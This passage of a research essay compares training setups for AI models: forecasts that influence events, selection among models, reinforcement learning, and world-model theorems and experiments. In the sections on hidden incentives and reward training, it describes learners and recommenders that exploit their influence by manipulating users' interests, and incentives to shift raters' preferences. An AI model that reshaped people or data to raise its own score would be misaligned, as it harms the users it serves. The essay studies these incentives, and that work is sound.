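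*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. One predictor's gain is then another's loss, so a change that makes the world equally easy for both to predict benefits neither.

### Training on data the model has influenced

Developers can keep training a forecaster on new outcomes after people start acting on its forecasts. The data then depends on the model, but gradient training still omits the second term. In the petrol example, a forecast that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.5, and one that starts at 0.85 rises to 0.99. In the bank example, small updates move a forecast that starts just below 0.6 towards 0.1, and one that starts just above 0.6 towards 0.9.

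The model's influence therefore matters a lot to the bank's customers, although training never compares the two results. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this training, a forecast that starts close enough to an accurate one will converge to it if it affects events weakly enough. They think such a forecaster is probably safer than one that maximises its realised score, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose them for making events more predictable.

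The companion post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that even a system trained in this safer way may optimise outcomes in order to find a forecast that comes true. Training may also fail to settle on a forecast. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can persuade drivers to stay at home, leaving the roads clear, and a corrected forecast of light traffic can then bring them back.

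The same reasoning applies to language models when their output reaches the web and developers include it in the next model's training data. A habit in the first model's writing can spread because the second model learns to predict text that contains it. But training doesn't reward either model for making the web more predictable, since each gradient step treats the documents as fixed. Douglas and colleagues went further by retraining only on successful games, which amounts to selecting by results.

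### Selection among models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested what happens when a second process chooses between models by their results. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data. For example, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such changes can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

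The experiments used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. In the inner loop, each learner improves by ordinary gradient steps. After a fixed number of steps, an outer loop compares the learners' latest results, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Both loops use the same measure of performance.

The simplest test has no inputs and two random numbers to predict, both with an average of zero. If predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best prediction for each would be 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number removes all the variation in the second at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 in total. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25 on it and none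 on the second.

In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per move, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only their immediate reward, so they should defect.

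Adding the outer loop changed only how Krueger and colleagues chose which learners to keep, not what they measured. The learners almost never exploited their influence in either test without the outer loop, but they often did with it, especially in large populations with frequent selection. They did so by predicting values above 0.5 in the first test and by cooperating in the second.

A longer time horizon explains part of this, since the outer loop can select for benefits that arrive several steps after an action. But learners in the second test cooperated even when selection took place after every step. A learner that switches to defecting gains for one step, and selection copies it. After that, its earlier defections lower its score below the cooperators', so defection does not spread easily. Selection can therefore favour a long-term strategy simply because a learner's current strategy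 is correlated with the situation its earlier moves created.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes had a similar problem without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, although Krueger and colleagues had to choose particular starting conditions to produce this. An outer loop is therefore not the only way to expose a hidden incentive.

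They then built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned to predict clicks through gradient steps. In the version with selection, the outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate.

Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The service typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more change than those without it only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence.

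The simulation was very crude, and Krueger and colleagues designed it so that recommendations would change users even without selection. It therefore shows that selection can amplify such changes, but not how much real services amplify them.

Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices accuracy now to make its environment easier, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without selection, although in small populations with selection at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to the changes in users. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because the copies diverged, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong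 for another.

A company could create a similar outer loop unintentionally by training several chatbots on fixed text, releasing them all and keeping the one whose users return most often. The company's choice rewards a chatbot for changing its users, even though no gradient step did. A single choice applies limited pressure, since picking the best of 16 models supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about what works. The pressure accumulates if the company repeats the process and starts each round from the last winner.

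### Reinforcement learning on whole outputs

Reinforcement learning selects for outcomes in every update. In the usual method, the model produces a complete output and the training program scores it. The program then makes every token in that output more likely if the score is high and less likely if it is low. An early token therefore gets credit for everything that followed, including the replies of people and other systems. If an agent's first email leads an airline to pay a refund, training strengthens the choices that produced that email.

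How much training rewards a model for influencing outcomes depends on what is scored. When people rate a single answer, the model can raise its score only through the answer's effect on the rater. Krueger and colleagues point out that this still leaves an incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. When the reward depends on completing a long task, training directly favours finding another route after the first one fails, which is goal-directedness in the sense of succeeding reliably.

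In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained on human preferences. The preference-trained models were worse at predicting every kind of text tested, from scientific papers to conversations with chat assistants. The gap remained after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the text they were to predict, so a superficial change in the outputs is unlikely to explain it.

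Only the true probabilities minimise the prediction loss. If a base model is already close to them, almost any reward that changes its probabilities will make it a worse predictor.

While generating text, the preference-trained models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Across 100 of their answers to the same prompt, the most common sequence of about ten words appeared in 60 on average. The repeated passages tended to come in the same order, with more varied wording between them. Base models showed no such structure, even after Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model had similarly varied wording overall.

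Li and colleagues suggest that the repeated passages serve as an implicit outline. They argue that an agent can plan only if its later actions are fairly predictable. A plan that needs ten correct choices in a row succeeds 35% of the time if each choice is right with probability 0.9, and 90% of the time if the probability is 0.99. Rewarding the final result therefore favours reliable later choices, which also corrects the excessive caution that Douglas and colleagues found in agents built from predictors.

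They also trained linear probes on Llama 2 to predict upcoming tokens from the model's internal activity, up to three tokens beyond the next one. The probes predicted the preference-trained model's future output more accurately than the base model's. But the preference-trained model's text is easier to predict in the first place, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, which weakens this result as evidence of planning. Probes on the base model predicted the preference-trained model's text better than probes on the preference-trained model predicted the base model's text. As with other probes, success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

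Maar and colleagues' interventions on rhymes and answers are better evidence that post-training strengthens some kinds of planning that prediction had already begun to produce. But instruction tuning is itself a form of prediction, so rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

### Must acting make a model predict worse?

In more recent work, another kind of reinforcement learning also made next-token prediction worse. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems, including continued next-token prediction on reference solutions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends only on whether the program passes its tests. The reward-trained version got better at writing working programs, but its loss on held-out reference solutions rose far above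 the base model's. In translation, reward training also raised the loss far above the base model's.

The third method also trains the model on its own output, but rewards output that resembles real text. The model writes several eight-token continuations, and a frozen copy of the original network converts each one into a list of internal features. A continuation gets a higher reward if its features match those of the real text and a lower reward if they match those of the other continuations. The penalty for matching other continuations stops the model from repeating one safe answer.

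This method matched reinforcement learning on programming accuracy without using tests, and it predicted reference solutions better than the version trained to predict them. The improvements held in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Training a model on its own output therefore doesn't have to make it a worse predictor, which weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion that the trade-off may be fundamental.

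However, the two results are compatible. With rich enough features, Jelassi and colleagues' reward and next-token prediction have the same ideal solution, which is to reproduce the true distribution of text. A reward for an outcome that is rare in real text has a different ideal solution, so pursuing it must move the model's probabilities away from the true ones. A large enough network might avoid this conflict by predicting or acting according to a marker in the prompt. Li and colleagues claim a necessary trade-off only for models of fixed capacity.

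Neither study tests whether reinforcement learning gives a model goals that last beyond the task. Marks and colleagues' coin-toss test is more relevant, but it covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show which stage gave Claude its preference between tasks.

The table sets out what each training condition rewards and the main evidence for it.

| Training condition | Behaviour it rewards | Evidence |
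|---|---|---|
| Prediction of fixed text | Accurate probabilities, and internal preparation for later tokens, but not influence over the text | Follows from the training procedure, and Wu and colleagues observed the preparation |
| Forecasts that affect events, compared by realised score | Making events easier to predict, sometimes with inaccurate forecasts | Proofs and simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues |
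| Gradient training on data the model has influenced | Forecasts that come true once published, without preferring the more predictable result | Proof by Oesterheld and colleagues for idealised training, and the learners without an outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simple tests |
| Selection among models by results | Changing users or the environment in ways that raise later scores | Krueger and colleagues' experiments, all in small artificial environments |
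| Reinforcement learning on whole outputs | Early choices that lead to rewarded results, even if the model predicts ordinary text less well | Follows from the training procedure, while Li and colleagues and Jelassi and colleagues measured the cost to prediction |

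## Whether goal pursuit needs a world model, and whether to train one explicitly

Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for finishing tasks without training it to predict what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that succeed at varied enough goals have learned how actions change the state of their environment, however they were trained. For these agents, the result refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent needs no internal model because it can keep checking the world, which is its own best model.

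### Reading an environment from an agent's choices

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the whole state.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. It can also be a choice between such lists, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves each goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

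In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P, and the agent must press it ten times, returning to it after each attempt. One goal is for the door to open at most r times, and the other is for it to open more than r times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent has to commit at the start. It can't influence how often the door opens after that, so a good agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action shows which one it chose.

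If P is 0.7, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so the agent should choose "more than six" when r is 6. It opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the agent should choose "at most seven" when r is 7. An experimenter who sees this switch can infer that P is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be about a tenth as wide.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to make the same two choices, because in each case the worse alternative is at most 62% as likely to succeed as the better one. It can choose the worse one and stay within that failure rate only when the two are almost equally likely to succeed, which makes the switching point slightly less precise.

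By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter can recover the whole set of probabilities without looking inside the agent. The error in each estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
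| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.007 |

Long goals therefore matter more than reliability. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate at depth 501 must have about as accurate a world model as one that achieves 90% at depth 51. The bound is weak for rare events. At depth 51, the error for an outcome with a probability of 0.01 can be twice the probability itself, so the agent's model might contain almost no information about that outcome.

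The variety of goals matters too. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a fixed rule for pursuing one goal picks one of five actions in each state, which amounts to about 46 bits of information. That is far too little to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities. The proof therefore uses the same agent's choices across many goals, although it needs only a small set of either-or goals, not every goal the agent could have.

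Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as orderly as possible must act deterministically. In the theorem, the controller's rule for acting counts as a model, so even a controller that always did the same thing would have one. This is a much weaker result than the theorem is often taken to show, which is that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

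### An experiment with unreliable agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals.

At every depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's success rate was, on average, within 4% of the best possible.

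This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which tend to be very good at some tasks and very bad at others. But the environment was tiny, and the experimenters could specify any goal in a precise logical language. A computer's files and running programs have far too many possible states to work through this way.

### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents they call myopic, which need to achieve their goals with their next action. Suppose one switch lights a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. The best agent flips the first switch, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1. Its choice shows which switch is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices can't narrow down any single transition probability.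 Such an agent therefore doesn't need a world model.

The theorem doesn't apply to next-token prediction, even though scoring one token at a time looks myopic, because a myopic agent outputs a choice and a predictor outputs probabilities. If a large collection of accurate reports describes people flipping the first switch, a good predictor must give "lit" a probability of 0.9 in that context, which is the transition probability. Training on one token at a time can therefore teach a model transition probabilities, which a myopic agent doesn't need, as long as the text records actions along with their results.

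The theorem about varied goals doesn't cover a predictor during training either, since the predictor's outputs have no effect on the text. When the model writes, its actions are tokens, and the only certain effect of a token is to make the text longer. From the model's choices, an experimenter could recover at most the fact that writing a token adds it to the text. The theorem also requires that it be possible to return to earlier states, which a growing text never does. The theorem is informative about language models only when they act on something outside the text, for example by sending commands to a computer.

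### A model that is present but perhaps not in use

Even there, the conditions don't quite hold, because an agent negotiating with an airline can't see the airline's booking system or its staff's instructions. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts to be equally flexible.

They also stress that the world model is encoded in the agent's policy, and that the agent may not use it to plan. For example, the policy could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from the table with either-or questions, although nothing in it calculates what will happen next.

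The method can also miss an agent's knowledge of its environment if the agent plans badly, because its choices are then poor evidence of what it knows. A probe of the agent's internal activity might still find that knowledge. However, the method's either-or questions work on a model whose weights are secret, and they avoid the risk that a probe learns the answer from its own training instead of finding it in the model.

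The model an experimenter recovers need not represent what causes what. If two features of the environment change together, an agent can achieve its goals by knowing the pattern, without knowing which feature causes the other to change. Coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs an approximately correct causal model to keep doing well when its environment changes in many different ways.

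The theorem requires an agent to have a world model but doesn't require anyone to have trained it explicitly, so it can be used to argue for or against explicit training. In *General agents need world models*, a conference poster about the same work, Richens and colleagues conclude that "We should focus on learning good world models", since there is no way to avoid having one. But the theorem also gives a reason to expect that training on enough varied tasks will produce a world model without a separate objective, provided the training succeeds. The paper itself suggests this as a possible explanation for abilities that appear in large models without specific training. The remaining dispute is a practical one about which kind of training can produce an accurate model with the available data and computing power.

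### LeCun's case for explicit models

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of training world models explicitly. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI, a company that builds them. AMI raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) summarises LeCun's 2022 position paper as arguing that predicting tokens can't produce the structured representations that planning and reasoning need. The position paper instead proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next list from the current one and the agent's action. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's representation of the next observation, so the system doesn't have to predict the observation in full detail.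 For example, a driving system could represent the cyclist ahead and ignore the leaves moving on the trees.

Zhu describes how an agent can plan with a model of this type. The agent encodes its goal as a list of numbers, tries out sequences of actions in the predictor, and finds the sequence that should end closest to the goal. It then performs only the first action, observes the result and plans again, which limits the damage from prediction errors. During training, the encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every image the same representation, so designers have to add something that keeps the representations of different images distinct.

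LeCun's recent statements are mainly about the physical world. In Paris in July 2026, Dina reports, he argued that even the largest chatbot, trained on everything written online, has learned less about the world than a child has by looking around. In Seoul that October, he said that next-word prediction works very well for programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, relaying the Korea Herald). He said a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while the industry has neither fully self-driving cars nor robots that can do a task without training for it.

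The comparison with teenagers is good evidence that current systems learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence that next-token prediction is the reason, because a teenager already has years of experience moving and seeing. Language models are also no longer confined to text. Zhu notes that researchers have begun to explore controlling robots with general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude.

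LeCun's view that a system should predict representations rather than raw observations has better support. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a link between a JEPA's training error and how far its plans fall short of the best ones. In their experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting inputs when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult. This bears more on video than on text, because someone writing about a drive has usually already left out details they thought unimportant, such as the leaves on the trees.

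### Language models as a special case

In a draft opinion paper from June 2026, Dubois replies that the choice between language models and world models is a false one. Dubois treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so each action changes the state by adding that token to the text. On this view, language models are a restricted type of world model.

The definition is consistent, but it settles very little. Dubois acknowledges that the rule is trivial and that everything of interest is in the model's choice of token. A program that printed random words would also fit the definition. Nor does the definition answer LeCun's objection, which is about the world that the text describes, because a rule for lengthening text is not a model of that world.

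Dubois's stronger reply is that LeCun confuses a model's inputs and outputs with what it represents internally. Othello-GPT receives and produces only moves, yet its activity encodes the board, and Llama 2 represents places and dates in a similar way. These findings refute the claim that a token predictor can represent only tokens. But they mostly concern the current state, and planning also needs a rule for what each action would change. The incoherent street map recovered from a model trained on taxi routes, and another model's failure to learn a law of gravitation, show that a good predictor can lack much of that rule.

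The paper also arranges training methods along a spectrum: predicting one token, several tokens, a summary of the later text, the network's own next internal state, and finally JEPA. All but JEPA can use ordinary text, and Dubois estimates that about 10¹³ tokens of it exist. A JEPA that takes account of actions needs records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. Dubois estimates that there are about 10⁹ such samples, or one for every 10,000 tokens of text. If these estimates are even roughly right, explicit world models of the physical world face a shortage of training data, whether or not their objective is better.

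Dubois agrees with LeCun that current language models fall short of the final aim, a model that predicts the effects of actions and supports planning with continual feedback. They disagree about whether researchers should build such a model by modifying language models or by starting again.

The two objectives may be mathematically closer than the dispute implies. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that the next-token loss has the form of a JEPA loss. A JEPA learns by matching two views of the same thing, such as two frames of a video. In next-token prediction, the two views are the text so far and its continuation. The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 keeps the representations apart.

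The same paper considers these poor views to learn from, because a passage and its continuation share the author's wording and style as well as the subject. The network is therefore likely to use some of its capacity to model style. The paper offers this as an informal explanation of why language models come to resemble vision models mostly by growing larger. On this account, next-token prediction can learn about the world, but inefficiently.

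### Agents that complete long tasks

Language-model agents have meanwhile become good at work that takes many steps. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It is hard to see how an agent could do this without anticipating the effects of its actions on a computer, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't plan.

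METR's results count less against LeCun's current position, because the tasks are largely software tasks, where he expects next-word prediction to work well. The results also don't meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, because a 50% success rate across a set of tasks doesn't guarantee a minimum success rate on every goal, and an agent never sees the full state of the computer it works on.

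The results also don't show what next-token prediction alone produces, because developers rewarded these agents for completing tasks during post-training. Because the agents write out their reasoning, they don't have to plan many steps ahead within a single prediction.

### Predicting what a terminal will print

Experiments that add a prediction objective and leave the rest of the training unchanged give more direct evidence about explicit training. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that work in a terminal, where a user types commands and the computer prints the results.

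The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task 16 times, and training made the commands from successful attempts more likely relative to the others. The model had the terminal's output in its context but wasn't trained to predict it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, and when all 16 failed the model had nothing to learn from. ECHO adds the ordinary next-token loss on the terminal's output, with a weight of 0.05, so the model learns what its commands did even when an attempt fails.

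| Starting model | Held-out tasks, rewards only | Held-out tasks, with ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, rewards only | TerminalBench-2.0, with ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on expert demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

The held-out tasks resemble the training tasks, while TerminalBench-2.0 is a harder public test. It has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, or 445 attempts, so the doubling for Qwen3-8B is a rise from 12 successes to 23. The model trained on demonstrations gained one success. The gains on the held-out tasks are more convincing. Qwen3-8B with ECHO also matched, on those tasks, the model that first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations and was then trained on rewards.

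The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the terminal's output when a stronger model was giving the commands. On the held-out tasks, ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's average loss from 0.29 to 0.07. Reward training alone hardly changed the loss, although it had raised the success rate from 34.2% to 54.9%. An agent can get much better at a set of tasks without getting better at predicting its environment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies to success across a wide range of goals and concerns what an outsider could infer from the agent's choices. The model may also have known enough about terminals from the start and learned to use that knowledge.

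The researchers also took a model already trained with ECHO and continued training it on the prediction loss alone, without rewards. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks. On two less familiar sets it rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points, after the researchers discarded attempts containing invalid commands, but on a third set it fell by 3.9 points. These are the best changes seen during the extra training, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Still, learning to predict the consequences of its own actions sometimes improved the model's performance without further rewards, although earlier rewards had already shaped how it acted.

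Too much weight on prediction was harmful. At a weight of 0.2, some training runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict and useless. The prediction loss doesn't directly reward a model for making its environment more predictable in this way, because it treats each output as given. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the decline to competition between the two objectives.

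ECHO's extra objective is both next-token prediction and explicit world-model training, which undermines a sharp contrast between the two. It uses the standard language-modelling loss, and it counts as explicit world-model training because the tokens it scores are an environment's responses to known actions.

### Consulting predictions before acting

Learning to predict might help a model even if it makes no predictions when it acts. Zhu describes a robot-control system, Fast-WAM, that learned to predict video while learning to choose actions. It performed about as well as comparable systems even though it skipped the video prediction when choosing actions. ECHO's agents also don't simulate the terminal before giving a command.

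In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite arrangement. Their system, WorldEvolver, involves no training. An agent proposes an action, and a separate copy of the same language model predicts the result. The predictor's prompt contains examples of what happened after similar actions, along with written rules drawn from its past mistakes. If the predictor is confident enough, the agent sees the prediction and can choose a different action.

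The baseline was the same agent without a world model. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in five attempts in two text environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). ReAct and ReflAct are ways of prompting an agent to reason before it acts.

| Environment and prompting method | Gemma-4-26B alone | Gemma-4-26B with WorldEvolver | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini with WorldEvolver |
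|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 24% | 26% | 49% | 51% |
| ALFWorld, ReflAct | 26% | 28% | 50% | 47% |
| ScienceWorld, ReAct | 44% | 52% | 66% | 63% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct | 42% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The weaker model, Gemma, improved in all four cases, by only two or three of 134 tasks in ALFWorld and by seven of 90 in ScienceWorld. GPT-5.4-mini improved in two cases and got worse in two, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can already infer the effects of most actions. Two earlier methods of adding a world model usually made agents worse, in one case cutting GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 49% to 39%.

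Prediction improved far more than planning did. In ScienceWorld, the share of observations that Gemma predicted word for word rose from 0.4% to 52%. Clearing the memory before each sequence of actions reduced that share to 21%, but clearing it before each task lowered planning success by only about one point. A wrong prediction does harm only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't recover.

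WorldEvolver's predictor is an ordinary language model given better notes, with no extra training objective, so it can't show whether training a world model explicitly is worthwhile. The results suggest that a capable agent gains little from a separate simulator unless the simulator has information that the agent lacks.

### Predicting several tokens on taxi routes

Zhong and colleagues changed the training objective and tested the result on the shortest-route taxi data. Their baseline predicted one token at a time. A second model learned to predict the next eight tokens. A third also learned to match its internal forecast for each later position to the network's activity after reading the route up to that position.

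| Training | Same state treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10.8% | 21.0% | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 11.4% | 18.2% | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens and internal states | 14.3% | 20.1% | 73.3% |

Predicting eight tokens is a modest extension of next-token prediction, since it uses the same text and kind of loss. The model became slightly more consistent and performed slightly better after detours, but these gains were roughly within the reported margins of error. It also became worse at telling different states apart. When the model treated a continuation as possible from only one of two states, it was right 29% of the time, compared with 36% for the baseline.

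The objective for internal states takes its targets from the network's own activity as it reads the same routes. It therefore needs no record of the taxi's true location, even though it isn't token prediction. It gave the best results on consistency and detours, but a model with a correct map would score 100% on every measure in the table.

Changing the data made a much larger difference in Vafa and colleagues' original experiment. The model trained on random walks was far more consistent and handled detours far better, although it also had more data. Random walks show where wrong turns lead, and training on shortest routes with a new objective can't supply that information.
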